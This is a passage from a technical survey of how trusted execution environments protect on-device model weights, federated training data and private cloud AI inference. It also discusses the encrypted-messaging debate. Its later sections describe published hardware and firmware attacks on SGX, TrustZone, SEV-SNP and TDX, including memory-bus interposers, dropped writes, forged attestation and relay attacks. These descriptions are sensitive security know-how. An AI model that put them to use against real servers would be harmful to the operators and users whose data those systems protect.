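| Unprotected system with the weights already in memory, UltraChat | Overhead of 2.5–3.7× | 1.3–4.9% slower |

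The last row matters for a phone that would otherwise keep its model in memory. UltraChat's prompts are short, so they require too little computation to mask the time spent loading the weights. TZ-LLM can keep some or all of the weights in secure memory between requests, which shortens the wait but leaves less memory for other apps. The same trade-off exists on an unprotected phone, so it is not due purely to security.

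TZ-LLM had a modest effect on other apps. An image recognition app that shared the NPU with the language model ran up to 3.8% slower than it would under ordinary sharing. Moving data to make room for the model lowered scores on Geekbench, a general speed test, by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt.

TZ-LLM is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models, because it loads every expert in advance, even those it will not use. It also keeps all the weights in memory while generating an answer, so it would need changes to suit a model like Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, which stays mostly in flash storage.

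The tests did not include a phone, and the prototype works only with Rockchip's NPU. Wang and colleagues examined an open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could divide it in the same way.

### The attacks these systems leave out

TZ-LLM does not protect against physical attacks, because TrustZone does not require memory encryption. Anyone who can read the memory chips can get the unencrypted weights without breaking the software protections. In a cold-boot attack, for example, the attacker chills the chips so that they hold their contents briefly without power, then reads them. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future hardware that encrypts memory. StrongBox and ASGARD also exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

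This is a serious omission when the likely thief is the phone's owner. Still, a system like TZ-LLM or ASGARD would stop someone who controls the operating system from copying the weights out of memory. An attacker would need laboratory skills or a flaw in the TEE to get them.

None of the three systems defends against side channels, such as a chip's radio emissions. TZ-LLM also reveals the size of each table of weights and how long each NPU job takes. This may disclose the model's structure, though not the values of its weights. Wang and colleagues knew of no public report of anyone stealing a language model's weights from a device through a side channel.

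### Protected virtual machines on Android

ASGARD extends pKVM, a hypervisor that is already part of Android. Google introduced the Android Virtualization Framework, which lets an app run code in a protected virtual machine, with Android 13 in 2022. *Android Virtualization Framework*, a presentation at that year's Linux Plumbers Conference, listed machine learning and the protection of intellectual property among the framework's intended uses and described TrustZone as "too privileged and fragmented to use" for such purposes. Google says that pKVM has about one-fiftieth as much code as the Linux kernel and that assigning devices to virtual machines is one of its aims. Qualcomm uses its own hypervisor, Gunyah.

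The first use on commercial phones, on devices that shipped with Android 14, was isolated compilation, which prepares Android's own code in a place where malware cannot alter it. This was unrelated to protecting models. In *AnBridge*, Farina, Della Corte and colleagues (2026) found no published examples of apps that use protected virtual machines, and the official documentation covered only isolated compilation. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) now presents the framework to businesses as a means of isolation, together with attestation and secrets management.

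One obstacle for developers is that an Android app's neural network usually runs as native code, compiled for the processor, while the rest of the app is often in Java. Farina and colleagues found that about 36% of the native functions in TensorFlow Lite use Java objects, which code inside a protected virtual machine cannot access. Their software, AnBridge, forwards requests for these objects to the app outside, so a developer can move the neural network into the virtual machine without rewriting it. On a Pixel 7 Pro, AnBridge added 2% to 14% to the time for typical operations, such as downloading or displaying an image. The virtual machine had 250 MB of memory, enough for their small test models but far too little for a language model.

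A protected virtual machine is also a weaker barrier than a full hardware TEE. Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* that everything on the ordinary side of an Arm chip shares one memory encryption key, if the phone encrypts memory at all. The hypervisor is a single point of failure as well, since one mistake in its tables could give Android access to a protected machine's memory.

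Kuhne and colleagues propose moving these virtual machines into Arm CCA, where each could have its own encryption key and the chip's firmware would enforce the separation. They tested this on a simulator and an older board because they lacked hardware with CCA. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that mobile devices did not yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines.

Some of the software for such phones already exists. Islet is a framework for running Android services under CCA, with attestation and encrypted storage. *Building Confidential Accelerator Computing Environment for Arm CCA* presents CAGE, which extends CCA's protection to GPUs without changing the hardware. If CCA reaches phones, a design like TZ-LLM could gain the memory encryption that TrustZone does not guarantee.

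### Apple's secure mode and the language models

Apple already shares an NPU between protected and ordinary work, but to keep users' face data away from the main operating system rather than to protect models. Since the A14 chip of 2020, its Neural Engine has had a secure mode for Face ID. A hardware controller switches the engine between ordinary tasks and those of the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, and resets it at each switch. A company that designs its own chips can build this sharing into the hardware, whereas TZ-LLM has to do it in software.

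It is unclear whether any phone maker runs a proprietary language model inside a TEE. Wang and colleagues described their system as the first attempt to do this with TrustZone, and they named no commercial product that does it. A phone maker could adopt such a system more easily than an app developer could, because makers are reluctant to let other companies' code into the secure world.

### Releasing a model to a customer's machine

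Companies also supply models for machines that their customers own, in places such as hospitals, factories and shops. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) describes a general design for protecting these models. The provider withholds the weights, or the key to them, until the customer's machine produces evidence that it is safe to release them.

Attestation establishes what hardware and software will run the model, while provenance records establish where the model and its other components came from and how they were built. A verifier needs to check both, because an approved machine could load a model that an attacker has altered, and a genuine model could run on a compromised machine.

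The evidence has to cover the accelerator as well as the main processor, because otherwise the machine's operator could read the decrypted weights on their way to the accelerator or inside it. Microsoft notes that accelerator drivers and direct memory access enlarge the trusted computing base (TCB), a problem phones share. On a server, a confidential GPU can partly address it.

The verifier releases the key on a renewable lease. If a lease lasts 24 hours and someone installs unapproved firmware, the new measurements will not match the approved ones at the next renewal, and the verifier will refuse to renew the key. A shorter lease catches such changes sooner, but a factory that loses its internet connection for a week could no longer run its model. A week-long lease would keep the factory running, but a machine with a newly discovered flaw could then hold the key for up to a week.

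Microsoft's approach for disconnected sites is to check and enforce the rules locally, and to postpone risky operations if the hardware cannot supply acceptable evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can delay security updates and oversight.

A lease helps when a machine falls out of date or an intruder alters it in a detectable way, but it cannot take back weights that someone has already copied. An owner who breaks the TEE once can therefore keep the weights after the lease expires. Microsoft relies on physical controls for threats that measurements cannot detect, but on a customer's premises the customer usually controls the locks.

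## Federated training moves back to attested servers, 2022 to 2026

Federated learning started as a way to train on people's data without moving it off their phones. Meta and Google have since moved parts of the work back to their own servers, inside TEEs, so that phones can check what the servers will do. Meta used a TEE only to help add up the phones' updates. Google now collects encrypted training data for some of its keyboard models and trains them entirely on servers.

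TEEs are better suited to servers than to phones, because servers have more memory and a standard form of attestation. Google's designers used TEEs only on servers, partly because few devices had a suitable one.

### Papaya

In an ordinary federated round, the server has to wait for the slowest phones. In *Papaya* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Huba, Nguyen and colleagues found that a round with 1,000 of Meta's users took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train. Google's system ignored the slowest phones, but the team found that these phones often have the most data, so ignoring them makes the model worse for the people who type the most.

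Papaya replaces rounds with continuous training. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it and returns an update whenever it finishes, and the server makes a new model after every 100 updates or so. An update counts for less if the model has changed several times since the phone downloaded it. The table compares three ways of training a next-word model, each after a million updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of next words the model rates as equally likely, so lower is better.

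| Method | Perplexity, all phones | Perplexity, phones with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 hours |
| Rounds, ignoring stragglers | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 hours |
| Papaya, no rounds | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 hours |

The 2016 version of secure aggregation works only in rounds, because the phones agree on masks with one another, which requires a fixed group. In Papaya, each phone instead shares its mask with an SGX enclave on Meta's server.

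Suppose phone A has an update of 5, phone B has an update of 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Phone A picks a mask of 40 and sends 45 to the ordinary server. Phone B picks 30 and sends 37. The server adds these and gets 82. Each phone has also checked the enclave's attestation and sent the enclave its mask over an encrypted channel. Once enough updates have arrived, the enclave releases the sum of the masks, 70. The server subtracts this from 82 and gets 12, the correct total, without seeing either update.

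Each phone in Papaya sends the enclave only a 16-byte seed, which the enclave expands into the full mask. The seeds from 1,000 phones total 16 KB. Moving data into an enclave is slow, and sending it the full updates from 1,000 phones would take about 6.5 seconds for a 20 MB model.

In tests on nearly 100 million Android phones, Papaya reached the same accuracy as training in rounds, up to five times faster and with about an eighth of the communication. It hides individual updates from Meta, but every phone still receives the model. Huba and colleagues left differential privacy to future work, so the summed updates could still reveal something about the people whose phones sent them.

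Meta later built a similar system for collecting statistics, also using SGX, which is described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024). Meta makes the enclave's code and hash available for audit, and phones check the attestation before they send encrypted data.

### What a dishonest operator could still do

Adding up updates in secret protects a user only if the other users are real. If a system releases only totals over 500 phones, the operator could simulate 499 phones that report 0, include one real phone that reports 7, and get a total of 7. This is called a Sybil attack, and it also works against the 2016 protocol.

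Noise would hide the 7, but if the server adds it, users have to trust the server. If each phone adds enough noise to hide its own update, the total for a round with 6,500 phones contains about $\sqrt{6500}$, or 81, times as much noise as necessary. Each phone could instead add a small share of the necessary noise, but if all the other phones in the round were simulated, a real user's update would be hidden only by that user's own share.

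In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) proposed that a TEE add the noise once, to the total, and that phones verify this before uploading anything. The Google researchers who wrote it included Dzmitry Huba, the Papaya paper's first author.

An operator who can run a verified program repeatedly can still weaken its privacy protection. Averaging 100 results that each contain fresh noise reduces the noise by a factor of 10. The operator might also run the program once with a person's data and once without it, then compare the results. Restoring a TEE from an old copy of its memory would also allow repeated runs, because the restored program would have no record of its earlier answer.

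### A key service that remembers

In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a program called the ledger runs in a TEE and holds the keys to all the uploaded data. Each upload comes with an access policy that lists which programs may process the data, in what order and how many times. One example policy allows a first program to select certain columns and a second to add them up with noise that guarantees $\varepsilon \le 1$, and lets each program read the data once.

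The phone encrypts its data with a new key, then encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. It includes the policy in the second encryption, so replacing the policy with a laxer one makes the key unrecoverable. When a server program requests the data, the ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy and its own record of earlier uses. The phone needs to verify only the ledger, which verifies everything else, so the data can be processed days after the phone uploads it.

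The ledger keeps its record of past uses in the same place as its private keys. An operator who restarts the ledger to erase the record also erases the keys, which makes the uploads unreadable. The ledger also enforces a time limit on the data by deleting a key. This limit is less reliable than the count of uses because a TEE has no trustworthy clock, so an operator could feed it the wrong time.

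A company may want to keep part of its program secret, such as the design of its model. Eichner and colleagues allow this as long as the secret code processes one person's data at a time, retains none of it when processing the next person's, and runs before the public code that limits each contribution and adds noise. Differential privacy holds whatever each person's data looks like, so it still holds if secret code has altered the data. If the secret code could process ten people's data together, the guarantee would fail, because the code could return ten outputs that all describe one person, and the noise would be too small to hide that person's data.

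In the first version of the design, each phone kept a list of acceptable programs and a record of what it had accepted, so outsiders would have had to examine phones one by one to find out what Google was running. A revision in March 2025 added a public log, run by an independent non-profit organisation, from which no entry can be removed unnoticed. Phones can reject any ledger software or policy that is missing from the log, so an auditor who reads the log can find every program that might process the data.

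Google first used the system for statistics, including summaries that a language model produces from user data inside a TEE. Training came next.

### Uploading the training data itself

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described the version that Google uses to train language models for Gboard. In this six-step process, the phones no longer compute updates.

1. An engineer writes the training program in Python. Google puts its full text into an access policy, along with hashes of the TEE software that may run it, and publishes the policy in the public log.
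2. A phone selects suitable training examples and fetches a public key from the key service, the successor to the ledger. The key service runs on several TEEs that keep matching records, so it can survive the loss of a machine. The phone checks that the service's software and the policy are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts the examples, binds them to the policy and uploads them. Its part in the training is over.
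4. When enough data has arrived, Google starts a root TEE, which will run the program. The key service checks the root's attestation against the policy and gives it the decryption keys.
5. The root checks the attestation of a group of worker TEEs and divides the work among them over encrypted connections. Google's experiments used as few as 14 machines.
6. The program trains the model, adding noise as it goes, and releases versions of it to Google. Everything else leaves the TEEs only in encrypted form.

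The policy can also set a limit on the total privacy loss. In Daly and colleagues' example, the program stops with an error if the privacy loss it calculates exceeds the limit.

The program can load material at startup that does not appear in the log, such as settings or secret code for processing each person's data. Auditors can still check that the guarantee holds by reading how the public part of the program uses this material.

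### A failure in round 206

Training can take weeks, and machines fail. A TEE that crashes loses its memory, so the program regularly saves its progress in encrypted form. An operator could use these saved copies to repeat part of the training.

Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress after every round and releases a noisy version of the model after every tenth. It crashes during round 206. The last release was after round 200, and saved copies exist from every round up to 205.

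The obvious choice is to restart from round 205, which loses only the unfinished round. The system also permits a restart from any of rounds 200 to 204, because the program has released nothing since round 200, so Google would learn nothing extra from the repeated rounds. It refuses a restart from round 199 or earlier, since the program would then reach round 200 again and release a second version of the model with different noise.

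If one weight should be 10, for example, the first release might give 13 and the second 8. Their average is 10.5, which is closer to 10 than either release. An operator who could crash the program at will could collect many such releases and average away most of the noise.

To enforce the rule, the key service records which saved copy goes with the latest release. The root TEE can release a result only by updating this record in the same operation, so a crash cannot leave the result public and the record out of date. A new root TEE receives the record when it starts and rejects older saved copies.

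### Why a fixed schedule needs less noise

Google measures privacy loss in zCDP, a form of differential privacy that makes it easy to add up the effect of many rounds. For the bell-shaped noise that Google uses,

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the privacy budget, $\Delta$ is the most that one phone's data can change the results, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. A smaller $\rho$ means stronger privacy. A phone that contributes more often has a larger $\Delta$ and needs more noise to hide it.

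In the old system, Google could not choose when phones took part. It let each phone contribute at most once every six days and had to allow for a phone that came back as soon as it could. In the new system, all the data is uploaded before training starts, so the program can use every upload once before reusing any.

For an English model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round, so one pass through them takes about 1,800 rounds. In 5,000 rounds the program makes about 2.8 passes, so it uses no upload more than three times. The table compares this with the old system for the same number of rounds and the same budget of 0.232.

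| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most times one phone can contribute | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between its contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise required (relative to the limit on each contribution) | 9.54 | 5.16 |

If the noise in every round were independent, $\Delta^2$ would be proportional to the number of contributions. Cutting contributions from eight to three would then reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{8/3}$, or 1.63, but the actual reduction was a factor of 1.85.

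The extra gain probably comes from the longer gaps between a phone's contributions. Google designs its noise to cancel partly from one round to the next, which makes the finished model more accurate. But if a phone contributes twice in quick succession, its contributions add up while the noise around them partly cancels, so the phone needs more protection. Longer gaps reduce this problem, and knowing the schedule in advance lets the program choose the noise pattern that best suits that schedule.

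Google can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. If the program hid this selection, the same amount of noise would give a stronger privacy guarantee, because an attacker would not know which rounds to examine for a particular person's data.

### The results so far

The new system also reaches more people. Google trained a Japanese model with the old system over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point during training, only 8.5 million contributed. 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for instance because their owners unplugged them. With the new system, Google gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data.

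Both versions trained for 3,000 rounds of 6,500 contributions, or 19.5 million contributions each. On average, each participating phone contributed 2.3 times in the old system, and each upload was used 1.1 times in the new one. The old system also drew more heavily on phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, while the new one used its uploads evenly.

A live test of an English model, with 3.5 million phones in each group, provides the strongest evidence of practical value. The best model from the new system had a privacy budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. People typed just as fast with it and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

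With this kind of noise, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members could correctly identify at most about 12% of members at the old budget of 0.641, and about 5% at the new budget of 0.215. So the old guarantee was already meaningful, if users trusted Google to add the noise. The new one is stronger, and outsiders can check the program that provides it.

Google could instead have used the improvement to increase accuracy, by keeping the old budget and adding less noise. It has not yet shown how much better this would make the keyboard. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration for each model, so they may not have found the best balance.

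### The limit of ten million weights

The largest model Google has trained this way has 10 million weights, seven times as many as its 2018 next-word model but 1/300 as many as Apple's 3-billion-weight model for phones. Google's 2024 papers had raised the possibility of training much larger models. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), for instance, said the approach should extend to large language models, because phones would no longer have to download or train the model.

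That obstacle has gone, but the servers have limits of their own. Daly and colleagues write that larger models may need GPUs in the worker TEEs and faster communication between the workers and the root. Confidential GPUs are already on sale, so this looks like an engineering problem, though a difficult one. Time is also limited: if decryption keys last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, the program has 24 days to finish, slightly more than the three weeks the English model needed.

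### Whether this is still federated learning

McMahan and Ramage introduced federated learning to the public in 2017 as a method that kept the training data on the phone. A system that uploads the training data is not federated learning by that description.

Google changed the definition of federated learning in 2024. The new definition doesn't specify where the computation happens. It requires that participants keep "full control over their data", over which programs may use it, and over how well those programs anonymise it. An access policy that a phone checks before uploading data is meant to provide this control.

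The new definition is arguably more useful because it is based on the protection users receive rather than on where the computation happens. Keeping data on the phone was always a means of protecting it, and a weak one when the updates revealed what people had typed. In the old system, users also could not verify what Google's servers did with the updates.

The phrase "full control" overstates the phone owner's role. The owner can opt out but does not read or approve policies. Google writes the training program, signs the policy and supplies the software that accepts or rejects it. The design would allow phones to require a second signature from an independent auditor, but in March 2025 Eichner and colleagues wrote that the production system did not yet do this. For now, the main check on Google is that someone reading the public log might notice a bad program.

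A TEE failure in the new system would expose the training examples themselves, whereas a failure of secure aggregation in the old one would have let Google see updates, from which it might have reconstructed some of a person's text. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from their threat model, and acknowledged that the new system was therefore "not fully robust to a malicious data center operator".

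Someone could also copy stored uploads and decrypt them later if the encryption weakens, even if the decryption keys have been deleted. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (December 2026) called for an urgent industry move to better encryption algorithms in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, after new findings about existing ones.

Calling the new system federated learning is defensible, then, as long as nobody repeats the old promise that the data stays on the phone.

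### What the change means for the model

In the new system, participants no longer need the current weights, so a company could in principle train a model on data from millions of phones without showing any of them the weights. This is a more complete solution than PPFL or GradSec, and it doesn't require a TEE on the phone.

Computing updates on the server from participants' data also makes some kinds of sabotage harder, because a participant can no longer invent an update. Participants can still upload false data, but the program limits how much any one contribution can change the model.

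Moving training to servers protects a model's weights only until the company ships the model to users. Gboard's language model corrects words as people type, so Google installs it on their phones, where an owner can try to extract it like any other on-device model.

The TEEs in this system protect users' data from Google. They were not built to hide the model from the company, which supplies the starting weights and receives the trained ones from the program unencrypted. The model also benefits, because it stays in the data centre during training.

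### Private inference in the cloud

A company that wants to keep its finished model secret can also run it on a server and let phones send their requests there. Without further protection, the company could read those requests. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a system meant to prevent this. The phone verifies the server, then encrypts the request so that only a protected environment on the server can read it. The model runs in that environment and returns an encrypted answer.

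| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Hardware at launch | Apple's own server chips | Google's AI chips, with TEEs on AMD processors | AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia confidential GPUs |
| Example of use | Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the device | Summaries of recordings on Pixel phones | Summaries of WhatsApp messages |

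Daly and colleagues describe all three as related to their training system, but note that they differ in their guarantees and in how much outsiders can inspect. One difference is whom the user has to trust. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Meta, for example, runs chips secured by AMD and Nvidia. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so its users depend on one company. Apple tries to compensate by publishing its servers' software for researchers to examine.

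Meta has expanded its system most visibly. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a text-only way to talk to Meta's assistant, and plans for Side Chat, which would let a user ask the assistant for private help with a WhatsApp conversation. Meta extended Private Processing to its AI glasses in September 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

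Inference does not need noise to hide a user's data, because the answer goes back to that user. A trained model goes to everyone, so Google's training system needs differential privacy as well as TEEs.

These systems give the model's owner protection that the designs for phones struggled to provide. Users have only black-box access to the model, so even those skilled with hardware have nothing on their device to extract. However, the company has to pay for the servers, and the feature doesn't work without a connection.

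### The dispute over encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it. An AI feature that sends messages to a server makes an exception to this, even if the server has a TEE. In September, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) challenged the companies' solution in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They contrast TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps guarantee mathematically that the company carrying a message cannot read it. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the device.

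*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* similarly argues that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself, and that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it locally. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues describe more generally how AI assistants challenge the privacy protections of encrypted messaging apps.

The companies argue that they need servers for work that phones cannot do. A server has to see unencrypted data to do most useful work on it, because computing on encrypted data still takes a lot of processing. Local models are improving, and *Trustworthy privacy for AI* describes them as adequate for many purposes, but its author still kept returning to the best hosted models. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* adds that people may not ask an assistant about a worrying symptom if they fear that someone will read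 the question, and that a provider's promise is not enough to reassure them.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a TEE with. A server that the provider cannot easily read gives much more privacy to someone who already sends questions to an ordinary chatbot. But if someone uses the feature on messages that no server could read before, they lose some privacy, and so may the other people in the conversation, who did not choose to use it.

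The critics' point about Meta is hard to answer, because a data centre's physical security does not stop the company that owns it. An operator determined to read its users' data would have the machines, the staff and as much time as it needed. A TEE makes this harder and riskier, because the operator would probably have to mount a deliberate attack, which employees might expose. This protects users against a curious engineer or a careless change of policy, but it is not a mathematical guarantee.

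Ordinary software mistakes can also compromise privacy. Before WhatsApp's feature launched, the security company Trail of Bits found several flaws that would have done so, and Meta fixed them all. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input left out of the attested measurement can become a weakness. For example, if a program reads a settings file that the measurement does not cover, an operator may be able to change what the program does without changing its attestation.

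Consent is a separate question from security. EFF wants a device's built-in AI to have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. A keyboard handles messages before the messaging app encrypts them, so the same concern could apply to Google's training system. Gboard's users can opt out of training, which is a weaker form of consent than opting in.

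## Attacks on the trusted hardware itself, 2018 to 2026

The designs for phones and the training systems on servers all assume that a TEE keeps out whoever controls the machine around it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly shown that this assumption can fail in SGX, TrustZone, SEV-SNP and TDX. Chip makers could fix many of the flaws with updates, but some of the most recent ones result from the way servers encrypt their memory, which an update cannot change.

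### Early attacks and their fixes

In August 2018 Van Bulck and colleagues published *Foreshadow*, an attack on Intel's SGX. Processors save time by starting instructions before checking whether the program may run them, and they discard the results if it may not. Software outside an enclave could read the enclave's memory using traces that this discarded work left in the processor's cache. The researchers also obtained keys that sign attestation reports, so they could vouch for enclaves that did not exist. Intel issued updates and changed its later chips. In 2019 ZombieLoad and RIDL read data left behind in a processor's internal buffers, while Plundervolt lowered the processor's voltage to cause errors. These were three distinct classes of attack on SGX in one year, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. Intel responded to them, and to further leaks up to 2023, with more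 updates, some of which slowed the processor.

TrustZone's weak point has mostly been the software in its secure world. In 2020, Cerdeira and colleagues found serious flaws in TrustZone systems from several suppliers, including Qualcomm and Huawei. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) showed that an attacker who controlled Android could extract keys from the secure world of Samsung's Galaxy phones. Newer phones stored keys in a safer format, but the attacker could make them fall back to the old one. Samsung patched both flaws in 2021, but an owner who wants to copy a machine learning model from their device can refuse such a patch.

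### How old data can pass as new

Suppose a server's processor encrypts each number by adding a secret that depends on the memory address. At one address the secret is 62. A program stores a 1 there while a customer is allowed to read a file, so the memory chip holds 63. When the permission ends, the program writes a 0, which should change the stored value to 62. If that write never reaches the chip, the chip still holds 63. The processor later subtracts 62, gets 1, and lets the customer read the file. It has decrypted the number correctly but can't tell from the number that it is out of date.

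Real servers use the AES cipher instead of addition, usually in a mode called XTS, but the encrypted value $c$ still depends only on the key $K$, the address $a$ and the data $m$:

$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

This mode keeps data secret but provides no integrity, freshness or protection against replay, as *YAVIN* (2026) notes. The first version of SGX, for PCs, added a version number $v$ that changed with every write:

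$$c = E_K(a, v, m)$$

With this formula, the old 63 would no longer decrypt to a valid value, because the processor would expect a newer version.

The processor has to store all these version numbers and protect them too. On PCs, this kind of bookkeeping took up about 27% of SGX's protected memory. At the same ratio, a server with 1 TB of protected memory would lose roughly 270 GB, and it would also have to check more levels of counters on each access. Intel and AMD left freshness out of the memory encryption on their current servers so that the encryption could cover large amounts of memory.

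With the shorter formula, the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted value, so a physical attacker who only watches the memory can tell when earlier data returns. In the example, anyone who has learned that 63 means "allowed" can read the customer's permission from then on. An attacker who can interfere with the memory can also keep an old value in place. Fixing this would require redesigning the processor's encryption engine, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for such a fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Intel gave up the PC version of SGX, which resisted these attacks, partly because it reduced performance.

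### Watching the memory bus

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University took the first approach in WireTap, published in 2025. They placed an interposer on the memory of an SGX server and recorded the encrypted traffic. Some of the data could take only a few values, so they could build a dictionary from encrypted values to real ones, as Intel (2025) describes. They could then produce attestation reports that looked the same as a genuine enclave's. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025).

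WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Within weeks, the same group extended the method to DDR5 in TEE.fail, which made it usable against Intel TDX and current AMD servers. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding stops a hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a protected machine's memory, but it did not stop the researchers from reading it through a board attached to the memory wires. They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025).

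The attack also affected Nvidia's confidential GPUs, although the researchers had not broken into a GPU. SecurityWeek explains that attestation of the GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine it works with. An attacker with a stolen key can make an unprotected machine look protected, so a company that checked the attestation and then sent its model's weights would be giving them to the attacker in readable form.

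An attacker can use a stolen attestation key far from the machine it came from. For example, someone could buy a server of the same type as a cloud company's well-guarded servers and extract its key. If a customer's verifier accepts any genuine chip with current firmware, the attacker can then use that key to impersonate one of the company's servers. The verifier can prevent this by also checking that the chip belongs to the company. *TEE Anchor* proposes an endorsement for this purpose.

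### Interfering with the memory bus

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also dates from 2025 and takes the second approach. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory, then silently redirects some protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers could read and write SGX memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP, using a board that cost less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had answered BadRAM, the same team's 2024 attack, with software fixes, but according to KU Leuven, Battering RAM showed that the underlying hardware was still exposed.

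DDR5 sends addresses to the memory differently, which made that kind of redirection impractical. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that instead makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The effect on a real server is the same as that of the missing write in the example of the customer's permission. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

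On TDX, trusted firmware keeps a set of address tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. When it creates a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. If those writes never reach memory, the table keeps whatever was there before, and an attacker can choose those contents in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address on the server.

The researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation still looked normal. This attack worked only in TDX's default mode. A stricter optional mode detects changes made with another machine's key, but it did not stop the researchers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, so a program with a backdoor could pass as the one a customer had approved.

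That forgery undermines systems in which phones send data to attested servers. It also matters to a company that releases weights to a machine on a customer's premises, because the customer can install a board at any time.

### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

Several other attacks on AMD's servers need no interposer. SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it in the Reverse Map Table. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when the server starts. If an attacker can interfere at that moment, the later checks rely on a faulty table.

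In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* (2025) described such an attack on all three generations of processors that supported SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a single write to the table was enough and that AMD released fixes. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found in *BREAKFAST* that a hypervisor could reroute the security processor's own memory requests and make it write values the attacker chose. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, another attack on the chip's internal routing, succeeded every time without physical access.

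Mior, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in November 2026, exploits a separate flaw in the same area. The researchers redirected the security processor's writes from main memory to a graphics card they controlled. The start-up checks passed, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, remained uninitialised, so the hypervisor could change the table. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the team read and changed a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious machine's attestation report describe harmless software.

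Mior requires control of the hypervisor and of the BIOS, the software that starts the server. Most intruders would not have both, but a cloud provider does, and SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the provider. The team tested one server chip of the latest generation, Zen 5. They think the two previous generations may also be affected but could not test them because they could not change the BIOS on those machines.

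*SKYFALL*, published the same week, describes another leak from the processor's cache, like Foreshadow. To find data quickly, an AMD processor uses a short hash of the data's address to guess where the data is in the cache. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker's request can briefly pick up data that belongs to someone else. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a protected machine fail to start, part of that machine's saved state stays in the cache, and the hypervisor can use matching hashes to read it.

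The researchers recovered a disk encryption key, but they had changed the test machine's operating system to pause while the key was within reach. They say a real attacker could get the same result with a known technique for running the machine one step at a time. SKYFALL reads secrets, whereas Mior can also change data and forge attestation.

AMD can fix these flaws in firmware, but new firmware cannot replace a root secret that an attacker has copied out of the chip. AMD derives a chip's attestation key from this secret and the firmware version, so a chip with old firmware should be unable to sign as though it had the new one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's server processors of 2021. Anyone who has the secret can calculate the key for a newer version and give a verifier proof of an update that the machine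 never installed.

### Attested connections to the wrong machine

Even if the TEE has no flaws, attackers can divert or relay an attested connection. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) examined two ways of combining attestation with TLS, one from Intel and one from a draft internet standard. In both, attestation replaces the server's usual certificate, so the client verifies what software the server runs but not whose server it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to a different machine, perhaps one with an interposer inside.

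A relay attack works even when the client specifies which server to connect to. An attacker who obtains a genuine TEE's temporary connection key can present that TEE's attestation from their own computer, which has no TEE, and use the stolen key to complete the connection.

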